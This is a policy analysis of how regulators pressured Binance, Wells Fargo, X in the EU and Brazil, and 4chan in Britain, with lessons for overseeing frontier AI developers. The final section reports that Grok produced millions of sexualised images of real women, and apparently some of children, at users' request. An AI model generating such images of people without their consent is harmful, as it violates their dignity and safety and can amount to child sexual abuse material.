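### What still deters Binance

Binance has already paid the $4.3 billion, so that money no longer gives it a reason to behave. The $150 million suspended penalty is too small to matter much. The serious threat is that the Justice Department could declare the 2023 agreement broken and revive the original charges, which could cost Binance billions of dollars more. Binance has already admitted the facts behind those charges. Tysen Duva, head of the department's criminal division, confirmed in October 2026 that the department was reviewing whether Binance had kept the agreement, according to 채 (2026), in *美 법무부, 바이낸스 43억 달러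 합의 이행 조사*.

This threat, like the suspended ban on ZTE, works only if officials are willing to carry it out. Duva praised Binance and other crypto companies for helping to stop online fraud, and said he wanted to focus on the positive side of the relationship. Investors seem relaxed. BNB, a token closely tied to the exchange, rose 7% in the week the investigation became public, though many other things affect its price.

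Binance has changed in some ways since its plea. It says it employs more than 1,500 compliance staff, about a quarter of its workforce, and it closed the Blessed Trust account in January 2026 after its own review. But it may still be slow to act on warning signs. International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) reports that, according to company records, Binance knew about some of an executive's suspicious transactions before it dismissed him and referred the matter to the Justice Department.

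The deterrent for executives elsewhere is probably weaker than it was in 2023. Most chief executives would still give up a lot of profit to avoid four months in prison, and few can count on a pardon.

### Wells Fargo and the growth cap

Wells Fargo never rejected its regulators' authority. It apologised, paid its fines, signed agreements and promised to improve, but repeatedly failed to keep its commitments. This left the authorities with a problem similar to open defiance, because persuasion and fines had both stopped working.

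Wells Fargo had set its branch employees sales targets so high that many opened accounts in customers' names without asking them. The bank later estimated that there may have been up to 3.5 million such accounts. In September 2016 it paid $185 million in penalties, equal to about three days of that year's profit. More scandals followed, including one in which the bank charged hundreds of thousands of borrowers for car insurance they did not need.

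On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banking groups, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in total assets. The Fed had not imposed this kind of limit before. A bank's assets are mostly its loans and investments, so once Wells Fargo reached the limit, it could make new loans only by reducing other assets. The Fed measured assets as an average over two quarters, which let the bank handle short-term swings. Janet Yellen, the departing Fed chair, said when announcing the order that Wells Fargo would not expand until it could do so safely. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year.

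The order let the bank keep serving its customers but set conditions it had to meet before it could grow again. Within 60 days, it had to submit plans for stronger board oversight and better risk control across the company. After the Fed approved the plans, the bank had to carry them out and have an independent firm review the results. The Fed would then decide whether the work was good enough.

Wells Fargo expected to finish the work required by the Fed's order within about a year. In December 2018, Reuters reported that the Fed had rejected the bank's plans and wanted stronger checks on management. The chief executive, Tim Sloan, resigned in March 2019, and Charles Scharf, an outsider, took over that October. According to Bloomberg, the Fed accepted a plan only in early 2021, three years after the order. The bank needed several more years to rebuild its controls. The Fed's governors voted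 unanimously on 30 May 2025 to lift the cap and announced the decision on 3 June, seven years and four months after imposing it. They kept the order's other requirements in force, according to RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025).

### What the cap cost, and whether it worked

Bloomberg estimated in 2020 that the cap had already cost Wells Fargo about $4 billion in profit, nearly as much as Binance's entire settlement. The cap probably cost the bank more in later years. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew by 58% and Bank of America's by 43%, while Wells Fargo's shrank slightly. If Wells Fargo had kept pace with Bank of America, it would have had roughly $860 billion more in assets. At its 2024 return on assets of about 1%, it would have made nearly $9 billion more profit a year.

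This calculation gives something close to an upper limit. The scandals alone would have driven away some customers, and a bank usually earns less on the last dollar it lends than on the average one. The cap also let the bank expand fee-earning businesses that use little of its balance sheet. Even so, the comparison shows why a growth cap can influence a firm that fines barely affect. The cost rises as competitors outgrow the bank, and the bank can stop it only by doing the required work.

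The bank did much of that work. Scharf said the bank had about 10,000 more people in risk and control jobs than in 2018 and spent about $2.5 billion more on them each year. When the cap ended, Wells Fargo (2025) announced a special award for its employees, worth $2,000 to each full-time worker, which suggests that the cap had troubled the bank.

It is harder to show that customers were safer. In 2022, while the cap was in force, the bank agreed to a $3.7 billion settlement with the federal consumer-protection agency over mishandled car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts. In a letter criticising the Fed's decision, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee also cited later cases, including a $35 million securities fine. Some of this misconduct began before 2018, and the bank's new controls may have helped to uncover it. Nobody can say how Wells Fargo would have behaved without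 the cap, since a new chief executive, other regulators and angry customers were also pressing it to improve.

The cap also caused some harm outside the bank. During the pandemic, Wells Fargo had too little room for the deposits and emergency loans its customers wanted. In April 2020 the Fed excluded government-backed small-business loans from the limit, on condition that the bank give up its profit from them. The Commerce Department had found no such compromise with ZTE, and its ban collapsed within three months. The growth cap lasted through presidents of both parties, partly because it left the bank open and put most of the cost on its shareholders. Another reason was that the Fed's governors decide such matters by vote, without needing the president's approval.

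### Who pays for delay

Until 2023, Binance earned more fees from Americans each month it put off compliance, while prosecutors had to keep gathering evidence. The company benefited from delay even though it eventually paid penalties. Wells Fargo had the opposite incentive, because each rejected plan meant more months without growth. The Fed could keep up the pressure without catching the bank in a new offence or winning a case in court.

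That kind of pressure seems well suited to frontier developers, which are racing to grow. The nearest equivalent to the limit on assets would be a cap on computing power. But seven years is far too long in AI. The Fed could also set its cap quickly only because it already supervised Wells Fargo, with examiners in the bank, quarterly reports on its size and clear legal power to stop unsafe practices. The Fed had none of these at Binance, and no American agency has all of them at a frontier developer.

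Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a licence for frontier AI to the US Senate in May 2023. Critics replied that licences protect large companies from new competitors, and experience in finance partly supports them. When New York introduced a special licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, several exchanges, including Kraken, left the state because they thought it too costly. A licence that applied only to the few developers training the most capable models would avoid much of that harm, since those companies already spend billions of dollars on each generation of models. It would also have to apply wherever a developer has customers, as money-laundering law did with Binance, or a developer could avoid it by moving its headquarters.

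## X after it left the EU disinformation code

The European Union applies its rules for large online platforms to foreign companies with users in the EU, much as American law reached Binance through its American customers. X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022, was the first company the EU fined under these rules. It had left the EU's voluntary code on disinformation two and a half years earlier. X has belonged to the same corporate group as xAI, a frontier AI developer, since March 2025, so some of the same people decide how both companies respond to regulators.

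### The code and the law behind it

The EU's first Code of Practice on Disinformation dates from 2018, and Twitter was an early signatory. A stronger version with 44 commitments followed in June 2022. It asked platforms to stop advertising money from reaching people who spread disinformation, act against fake accounts, work with fact-checkers, keep searchable archives of political advertisements, and give researchers data. Each signatory chose which commitments to accept and reported on its own progress, and nobody could fine a company that did badly.

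In early 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, criticised Twitter's first report under the new code for its lack of data. Twitter left the code that May. Thierry Breton, the commissioner then responsible for digital rules, replied that leaving did not free the company from its obligations.

He was referring to the Digital Services Act, a binding law whose strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. X had more than 100 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the Commission had placed Twitter in this category on 25 April 2023, a month before it left the code, and those duties applied to it from 28 August.

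Under the Act, X must assess each year how its service could spread illegal content or harm elections, children and basic rights, and then reduce those risks. It must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, keep a public archive of all its advertisements, and give qualified researchers access to data already public on the site. The last two duties are much like those in the code, so X escaped very little by leaving it. The Act's preamble also lets the Commission count an unexplained refusal to join a code against a company when deciding whether the company broke the law.

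X's first risk assessment arrived 17 days late.

### How long enforcement took

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 28 August 2023 | |
| Commission opens formal proceedings | 18 December 2023 | Nearly 4 months |
| Preliminary findings | 12 July 2024 | 7 months |
| X's reply | 26 September 2024 | 2½ months |
| Decision and fine | 5 December 2025 | 14 months |
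| Commission accepts X's corrective plan | Mid-July 2026 | 7 months |
| Deadline for carrying out the plan | Mid-January 2027 | 6 months |

Preliminary findings work like a list of charges, which the company can answer before the Commission decides. The Commission let X's outside lawyers read the full file for five days in a closed room, but X demanded copies of far more documents. The dispute over access moved X's deadline by only 48 days. Most of the delay came afterwards, when the Commission took 14 months to turn its findings into a decision.

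In February 2025, X asked the Commission for "prompt feedback" on its arguments, and the Commission answered two days later that it would examine them carefully. X's merger with xAI that spring raised new questions about who owned the platform, which may explain part of the Commission's delay. The EU was also negotiating with Washington over tariffs, and many observers suspected that the Commission was delaying for that reason, though it denies linking the two.

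### What X did wrong

The largest part of the fine, €45 million, was for the blue checkmark. Twitter had given it to well-known accounts after confirming who ran them. Under Musk, anyone could buy it with a subscription, but X kept the same symbol and the word "verified". X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). X also showed subscribers' replies higher up, so an impostor could pay to look authentic and reach more people.

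Another €35 million was for the advertising archive. Users had to choose one country and one advertiser before searching, so they could not find campaigns by advertisers they did not already know about. The search tool then made the user's browser check for a result 100 times, two seconds apart, so every report took three minutes and 20 seconds, even an empty one. When a French research institute looked for a sample of advertisements in the archive, it found only 58% of them.

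The remaining €40 million was for obstructing researchers. X approved no applications for data before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them. It rejected some applicants only because they worked outside the EU. Its terms of service also banned scraping, the automatic copying of public pages, so researchers had no permitted way to collect the data themselves.

X argued that the law was vague and new, and that the Commission had published no guidance on it. This argument is somewhat persuasive for the checkmark. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that badge holders had to confirm a phone number and that X ran a separate scheme for politicians and companies. The argument is much weaker for the archive, because ambiguity in the law doesn't explain a fixed delay on empty files.

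None of the three grounds for the fine concerns what people may say on X, as Daphne Keller, a specialist in platform law at Stanford, wrote that day in *The EU's Fine Against X Is Not About Speech or Censorship* (2025). The Commission fined X for the breaches that were easiest to prove. It had also opened an investigation in December 2023 into how X handles illegal content and wider risks, which is closer to the subject of the old code. That part was still unfinished in July 2026, according to BSS/AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

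### The size of the fine

The Commission made X's Irish subsidiary, two American holding companies and Musk jointly liable. One of the holding companies, X.AI Holdings, was also xAI's parent.

The law caps each fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover. X's turnover is redacted in the published text, but the text states that all three fines together come to less than 6% of it, so X's 2024 turnover must have been at least €2 billion. Because the cap applies to each breach separately, the Commission could have fined X €360 million or more. The maximum would have been much higher if the Commission had counted the turnover of every company Musk controls, which it regards as a single economic unit. The Commission asked X for that unit's turnover, but X did not supply it.

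The Commission reduced X's fine because this was its first decision under the Act. The reduced fine came to about €4.4 million for each of the 27 months the breaches lasted. The Commission later fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). That case involved illegal and unsafe goods, so the larger fine doesn't prove that the Commission was lenient with X.

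The orders attached to the fine may have mattered more to X than the fine itself. X had 60 working days to propose changes to the checkmark, and 90 to make them and to submit a plan for the other two breaches. If it missed these deadlines, the Commission could charge it up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. On annual turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be about €274,000 a day, or €100 million a year. As a last resort, the Commission can start a procedure to block X, which Brazil's Supreme Court blocked in 2024.

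### Pressure from Washington

*Unpacking the Politics of the EU's €120M Fine of Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2025) recounts that Musk called for the abolition of the EU the day after the fine. President Trump called the fine censorship. Later that month, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named the AI developer Mistral as one possible target. The State Department then barred five people from entering the United States. One was Breton, who had left the Commission more than a year earlier, and the others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The bans couldn't change the decision to fine X, but officials working on the next case now have to consider how it might affect them personally.

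In late January 2026 the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published the full decision, which the Commission had kept confidential. This probably helped the Commission, because the text is mostly evidence about badges, waiting times and application forms. Fabbri argues that outsiders could have reproduced most of that evidence, so there was little reason to hide it. The EU's ombudswoman had already criticised the Commission for refusing to consider releasing X's 2023 risk assessment (European Ombudsman's *Commission should analyse risk assessment report of social media firm X* (2025)).

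X and Musk asked the EU's General Court in February to annul the decision. An appeal doesn't suspend the fine, so the company had to pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. In *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) expect the judges to examine the limits on access to evidence. If X wins on that point, the Commission may have to give later defendants more documents and time.

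On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on X's side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) describes the case as the first challenge to enforcement of the Act to reach the court. The department objects that the Commission ignored the legal separation between a company and its shareholders, and reached American firms that have nothing to do with X's service in Europe. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that this was the department's second intervention for a Musk company in three months, after the lawsuit over xAI's turbines. A Commission spokesman replied that making such laws is the EU's "sovereign right".

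Even if the American argument succeeded completely, X's Dublin subsidiary would still owe the whole €120 million. The argument could do more damage to future cases, because if the Commission may count only a subsidiary's turnover, a company could limit its fines by keeping its European subsidiary small.

### What X has changed

X submitted its proposals for the checkmark by 12 March 2026 (Bloomberg, *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says*, 2026), about when its 60 working days ran out. In the EU and three neighbouring countries, it now calls paying users "Premium" instead of "verified". On its help page, X describes the change to Europeans as "business as usual" (X). The blue symbol remains, and subscribers' replies still get higher placement. The Commission had told X to stop any misleading promotion of badge holders, and X can argue that with the new label, the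 promotion no longer misleads anyone.

The plan for the other two breaches goes further. In the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X promises to make its advertising archive faster and easier to search, add more information about each advertisement, and let other software query it. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* adds that users will be able to filter by content and targeting criteria. X also promises researchers free access and quicker answers, and its terms will no longer forbid them to scrape public data. An outside auditor will check the work, and X must carry out any recommendations.

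National regulators, who advise the Commission through a joint board, judged the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission accepted it a month later after clarifying several points. The regulators' concern was reasonable. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that X had changed auditors after receiving the only critical report in the first round of audits under the Act.

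Bekavac and Palmieri also tested how much researchers can learn once a platform grants them access. They used automated accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through the official research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. X promises "appropriate volumes of data" but doesn't define them, so it could approve every application and still withhold much of the important data. Its promise on scraping may be more useful, because researchers can use scraped data to check what X gives them, though X could still block scraping by technical means.

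As of early December 2026, X has changed the wording of its badge in Europe. It has until mid-January to finish the rest, and the audit comes after that.

TikTok settled a similar complaint much faster than X did. The Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's advertising archive in May 2025, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* describes binding commitments that addressed all of them. The Commission accepted the commitments about seven months after the findings, on the day it fined X, and imposed no penalty on TikTok. X took two years to get from preliminary findings to an accepted plan.

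### The promises to Ofcom

X has also made new public commitments in Britain, which the media regulator Ofcom (2026) accepted on 15 May 2026. Ofcom can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for failing to deal with illegal content. In December 2025, it began checking how the largest platforms handled reports of hate and terrorist material. By May 2026, it was also investigating X over sexual images made with Grok.

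X promised to review suspected illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. Both targets apply over three-month periods, and only to posts that people report through a special British form. If X finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs an account, it will block access to that account in Britain. It will also consult experts who complained that it had ignored their reports. It has to send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year.

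These terms are far more precise than most voluntary AI commitments, but they still allow some slow reviews. If X reviewed 85% of reports in 12 hours on average, the other 15% could take almost four days on average and X would still meet both targets. The targets also cover only how fast X reviews a post, not whether it makes the right decision. Ofcom got the promises within about five months without a fine, and it kept its investigation open, so X still had a reason to cooperate.

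### Did the law bring X round?

*The European Commission has approved X's action plan* (Giannetti, 2026) says that X "has bowed" to the Digital Services Act. The dates partly support this. Before the fine, X made only small changes, such as a temporary banner explaining the checkmark. Once it faced fixed deadlines and daily penalties, it produced new wording and then a plan. xAI's safety frameworks likewise appeared just before dates set by law. The voluntary code had no comparable influence on X, which left the code but stayed in the EU, where it had about 95 million monthly users in early 2025.

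A less flattering account is that X bought more than three years of non-compliance cheaply. If X meets its deadline, complying will have taken over 40 months from the day the duties began, at a cost of about €3 million a month. During that time it sold misleading badges, and researchers had little access to its data through the European Parliament election of June 2024. Researchers can't fully recover that data later, because users and X have since deleted many of the posts. X may not have planned all this, though, since it could have believed its own legal arguments and the Commission caused much of the delay.

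This second account fits the years before December 2025 better, because X, like Binance before 2023, lost nothing extra by waiting. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* argues that X has no reason to fear the law while the Commission is afraid to enforce it. The Commission eventually enforced it despite American threats, and X then began to change its behaviour, but the changes so far have been inexpensive. The unfinished investigation into illegal content could require X to alter how it runs the service, which X would probably resist much harder.

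If a regulator took 40 months to rule on a frontier model, hardly anyone would still be using the model by then. The Act already allows the Commission to move faster in urgent cases by ordering temporary measures before it finishes an investigation, but the Commission did not do so over the checkmark, the archive or the researchers' data.

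## X in Brazil and 4chan in Britain

Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in 2024, a step the European Union has not tried, and X gave in after three weeks. X had at least 20 million users in Brazil, money in Brazilian banks and a sister company that needed a Brazilian licence. The American message board 4chan has users in Britain but almost nothing else there, and it has refused to pay any of its British fines.

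### How Brazil came to block X

The dispute grew out of criminal investigations into attacks on Brazilian democracy, including the January 2023 storming of Congress and the Supreme Court by supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who leads these investigations, ordered platforms to suspend accounts he linked to the attacks. In April 2024 Musk called the orders censorship and announced X would restore the accounts. Moraes opened an inquiry into Musk and threatened X with a fine of R$100,000 a day for each account it restored.

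In August, Moraes ordered X to block several more accounts, including a senator's. When X refused, he threatened to arrest its legal representative in Brazil. On 17 August the company closed its Brazilian office, saying it wanted to protect its staff, but kept the service running. This left Moraes with nobody at X to whom he could deliver orders. Brazilian law requires foreign companies operating in the country to have a representative there, so on 28 August the court posted an order on X giving the company 24 hours to name one.

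X let the deadline pass. On 30 August, Moraes told the telecom regulator, Anatel, to have internet providers block the site until X named a representative, obeyed the removal orders and paid its fines. Anyone who used a VPN to get around the block faced a fine of R$50,000 a day (about $9,000), which is more than a year's average pay in Brazil. He also ordered Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but dropped that part within hours. Five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld the block on 2 September, though one, Luiz Fux, objected to fining users who had taken no part in the case.

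### The pressure on Starlink

X had too little money in Brazil to cover its fines, so Moraes also froze the accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Starlink had more than 200,000 Brazilian customers. It told Anatel on 1 September that it would not block X until the court unfroze its accounts. Anatel's president warned that Starlink could lose its licence, and two days later the company agreed to block X while it contested the freeze.

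On 13 September Moraes had two banks transfer R$18.35 million from the frozen accounts to the government to pay the first fine, and then unfroze the accounts. About R$11 million of this, or 60%, came from Starlink, which had not broken the removal orders.

### What X did to return

X briefly came back on 18 September, when it began sending its traffic through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites. Internet providers could not block X's new addresses without blocking other sites too. X said its return was accidental. Cloudflare helped Anatel separate X's traffic from that of other sites, and Moraes set a further fine of R$5 million a day.

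By then X was preparing to comply. On 20 September it named a legal representative, the same lawyer who had held the job before the office closed, and blocked the accounts Moraes had listed. It then paid R$10 million for the two days it had been back online and R$300,000 for a fine on the representative, bringing the total to about R$28.6 million, or $5.2 million. X first sent the money to the wrong bank, which caused a delay of a few more days. Moraes lifted the block on 8 October, after 39 days.

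The fines were small for a company of X's size, and X had ignored them for weeks, so the loss of users probably mattered more. Estimates of X's Brazilian audience ranged from about 20 million to 40 million. Bluesky, a smaller rival, gained more than two million users within days of the block, most of them Brazilian. Many of them presumably went back to X or used both, and X has not published figures showing how many users it lost permanently.

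### Objections to the block

Moraes had a great deal of personal power. The court opened its main inquiry into online attacks in 2019 without a request from prosecutors, and its chief justice chose Moraes to run it instead of assigning the case by lot, the usual method. Many of his orders were secret. With X, he issued the orders, decided that the company had broken them and set the penalties. His defenders reply that the full court upheld the inquiry by ten votes to one in 2020, and that the panel reviewed the block within three days. That review was faster than the one Anthropic got when the Commerce Department suspended its models, but it was not very independent because Moraes sat on the panel.

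The treatment of Starlink is harder to defend. Musk controlled SpaceX but owned only about 40% of it, and the other shareholders had no say over X. Moraes reasoned that Musk's companies formed a single economic group in practice. Brazil's civil code lets courts ignore the separation between companies when someone abuses it, but under a 2019 amendment, belonging to the same group is not enough. X arguably abused the separation by removing its staff while continuing to do business in the country, but there is little sign that Starlink's managers had any part in this. The objection would be weaker today because Musk has since merged X and xAI into SpaceX.

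The block also kept millions of people who had broken no law from posting on X, five weeks before local elections, because of a dispute over a few accounts. Moraes had tried narrower measures first, and X could have ended the block at any time by obeying the law. This is a reasonable defence of the block but not of the fines on VPN users, who could not make X comply. No one is widely known to have paid one.

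After Brazil came into conflict with Moraes's critics in Washington, the US government imposed financial sanctions on him in July 2025, citing censorship and his role in prosecuting Bolsonaro. It lifted them that December.

The threat of a block works only if the company wants the country's users enough to comply. In February 2025 Moraes blocked Rumble, an American video site, for refusing to name a representative. Rumble had already left Brazil in 2023 to avoid court orders there. This time it sued Moraes in Florida, and it was still blocked months later.

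### 4chan and Ofcom's demands

4chan lets people post anonymously, and some of its boards carry pornography. According to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*, the site has more than 20 million visitors a month, about 1.4 million of them in Britain. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a site with British users must assess the risk that they will encounter illegal content and keep children away from pornography, wherever the company is based.

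Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that the regulator asked 4chan for its risk assessment on 14 April 2025, and later for its worldwide revenue, which helps determine the maximum fine. Ofcom received neither. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000 for this, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it added £450,000 for the lack of age checks, £50,000 for the missing risk assessment and £20,000 for omissions in the terms of service. It gave the site until 2 April to fix all three problems and set new daily penalties totalling £800.

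The daily penalties gave 4chan little reason to hurry. The first set stopped at £6,000, as Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) confirms, and the second could run only until 1 June, reaching about £48,000. If 4chan never complied, it owes a total of roughly £594,000, and further delay since June has cost it nothing. The growth cap on Wells Fargo, by contrast, became more expensive every year. The law allowed Ofcom to fine 4chan up to £18 million, but a larger fine would have made no difference because the company does not intend to pay.

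In July 2026 Ofcom asked for the £520,000 again and sent its payment details. 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as he had done before (Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*).

### The American lawsuit

4chan did explain its refusal. On 27 August 2025, it and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) describes the suit as an attempt to have the Online Safety Act declared unenforceable against the two forums. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights, including free speech, and conflicted with an American law that protects websites from liability for what users post. They also said the demands had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had sent them by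 email instead of through the treaty between the two countries (Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void*).

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 without ruling on any of this. Foreign governments and their agencies are generally immune from American lawsuits. Commercial activity is an exception, but he found that Ofcom had acted as a regulator. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) quotes him as writing that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

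Ofcom won the case, but the opinion makes its fines look very hard to collect. Since 4chan has no property in Britain, Ofcom would probably have to ask an American court to enforce them, where 4chan could use the shield. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Contreras's remark that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. They also don't have to enforce foreign penalties, even when no constitutional right is involved.

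Byrne considers 4chan's constitutional arguments plainly correct, but the largest fine, which concerns age checks, is a difficult example for him. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of pornography. An American judge might therefore consider the British demand for age checks constitutional but still decline to enforce a foreign regulator's fine.

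Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts get in the way, "we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne called this an admission of defeat, but Dawes was describing what might happen. Ofcom says it is still pursuing the debts, though it has not said how it would collect this one.

### Fines on other sites

4chan is not unusual in leaving its Ofcom fines unpaid. In *Online Safety Act* (2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety, Oliver Griffiths, reported 31 fines on 11 companies, worth more than £7 million in total. Two companies had paid a total of £135,000, or less than 2%. Ofcom started with small, high-risk sites that are mostly abroad, and some of them have registered in places where companies need to disclose little about their owners. The FCC had trouble collecting fines from robocallers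 for a similar reason.

A company that doesn't pay its fine may still change its conduct. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account of Dawes's evidence that, of the nine companies that hadn't paid, four had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. One company that did pay, the pornography provider First Time Videos, also blocked British users (Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*). Byrne says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four have refused, all of them his clients. He is complaining about British overreach, but if he is right, most foreign companies at least avoid open defiance.

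Large companies also fight Ofcom, but they do it in British courts. Meta, TikTok and X challenged its demands for data on how many users had seen harmful content, and lost in the High Court on 30 October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Meta was engaging with the regulator "despite suing us three times" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). These companies have offices and revenue in Britain, and Ofcom can send bailiffs to seize their property if they don't pay.

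### The court orders Ofcom has not used

Ofcom's one strong remaining tool against 4chan is a court order under the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023). A service restriction order makes other companies, such as payment firms and advertising services, stop working with a site. If that would not be enough, Ofcom can seek an access restriction order, which makes internet providers or app stores block the site in Britain. Both are third-party cut-offs, but a court has to approve them, whereas the FCC can remove a phone carrier from its database by itself.

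Ofcom has apparently not yet obtained either kind of order against anyone. Linklaters' *The UK’s Online Safety Act heats up* notes that the regulator threatened 4chan with them and later came closer to using them against an online suicide forum, which reports have linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the forum's American operator £950,000 and prepared to ask a court for a block. The operator then closed a gap in its block on British visitors, after which most could not get in without a VPN. Major search engines had also removed their links to the forum. In July, Ofcom (2026) announced that it no longer had legal grounds for an order, because the Act requires a continuing breach. The fine remained unpaid, but Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) confirms that non-payment alone cannot justify a block.

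The threat of a block had therefore achieved most of what a block would have done. But the operator can remove its restrictions at any time, and Ofcom would then have to start preparing a court case again. Griffiths has suggested that Parliament allow orders that take effect automatically if a site reopens, orders for unpaid fines, and orders that extend to copies of a blocked site. He would also let a court act early in urgent cases if Ofcom had grounds to suspect a breach. Byrne describes early blocking as more or less unilateral censorship. That description overstates what Ofcom asked for, since a court would still decide on any block, though the lower standard of proof would make mistakes more likely.

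4chan has not blocked British users, so Ofcom doesn't face the problem that stopped it in the forum's case. Ofcom hasn't explained why it has not applied for an order. One possible reason is that a block would accomplish little. Users could evade it with a VPN, and Byrne says 4chan has already accepted the risk. About 7% of 4chan's audience is in Britain. A block might still protect some British children from pornography, but it probably wouldn't persuade 4chan to introduce age checks.

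Another possible reason is the reaction in Washington. Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove the immunity that Ofcom relied on to win its case and let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders.

### What it takes to reach a company

| | X in Brazil, 2024 | 4chan in Britain, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Bank accounts, and Starlink's accounts | None known |
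| Staff | An office until August, then a legal representative from September | None |
| Customers | At least 20 million users | About 1.4 million visitors a month |
| Suppliers | Internet providers, Starlink and Cloudflare helped with the block | No court order to suppliers so far |
| Courts | The Supreme Court enforced its own orders | Fines probably depend on an American court |

X withdrew its staff from Brazil in a day, and it could have moved its money too if it had planned ahead. It could not move its Brazilian users, and Brazilian internet providers controlled their access to the site. Customers therefore seem to be the most lasting source of influence over a foreign company, provided that the authority can order local firms to cut them off and that losing them would hurt the company. Binance was vulnerable for much the same reason.

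Most frontier developers are closer to X than to 4chan. They sell subscriptions and business services in many countries, often through cloud companies that have local offices and a lot to lose. A developer abroad that gives away its model weights would be harder to reach. A country could block its website, but people who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

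## Regulators' response to Grok's sexual images

In December 2025, xAI let everyone on X generate and edit images with Grok. A user could reply to someone else's photograph, tag the Grok account and ask for the person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok posted the result publicly. By early January, users had done this to a great many women and some children. Unlike 4chan in Britain, X and xAI had staff, revenue or millions of users in most of the countries that objected. Authorities quickly got changes to Grok, but their main cases were still open almost a year later.

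### How many images Grok made

Plaintiffs most often cite an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X once sued over earlier research. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, explains that the group took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made, and scaled up the results. The group estimated that between 29 December and 8 January Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X, or 190 a minute, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

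The figure for children is the less certain of the two. At half a percent of 4.6 million, it must rest on roughly 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low. Ages are also hard to judge from a picture. The group counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 3 million images were not nudes. It did not examine users' requests, so it couldn't say how many images showed real people who had not consented. The New York Times, which counted only sexualised images of women, estimated at least 1.8 million over nine days.

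Oregon's lawsuit also cites the reports of suspected child exploitation that X and xAI send to a national clearinghouse. The number of reports rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The reports cover material of every kind, and better detection would also increase their number, so they are weak evidence about Grok.

### Restrictions within days

| Date (2026) | What authorities did | What X and xAI did |
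|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself | |
| 8 January | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | |
| 9 January | | Both companies answered Ofcom; the Grok account stopped making images for non-paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X | |
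| 14 January | California's attorney general announced an investigation | X said the Grok account would no longer put real people in revealing clothes |
| 16 January | California sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | |
| 26 January | The Commission opened formal proceedings against X | |
| 3 February | Britain's data-protection regulator opened an investigation; French police searched X's Paris offices | |

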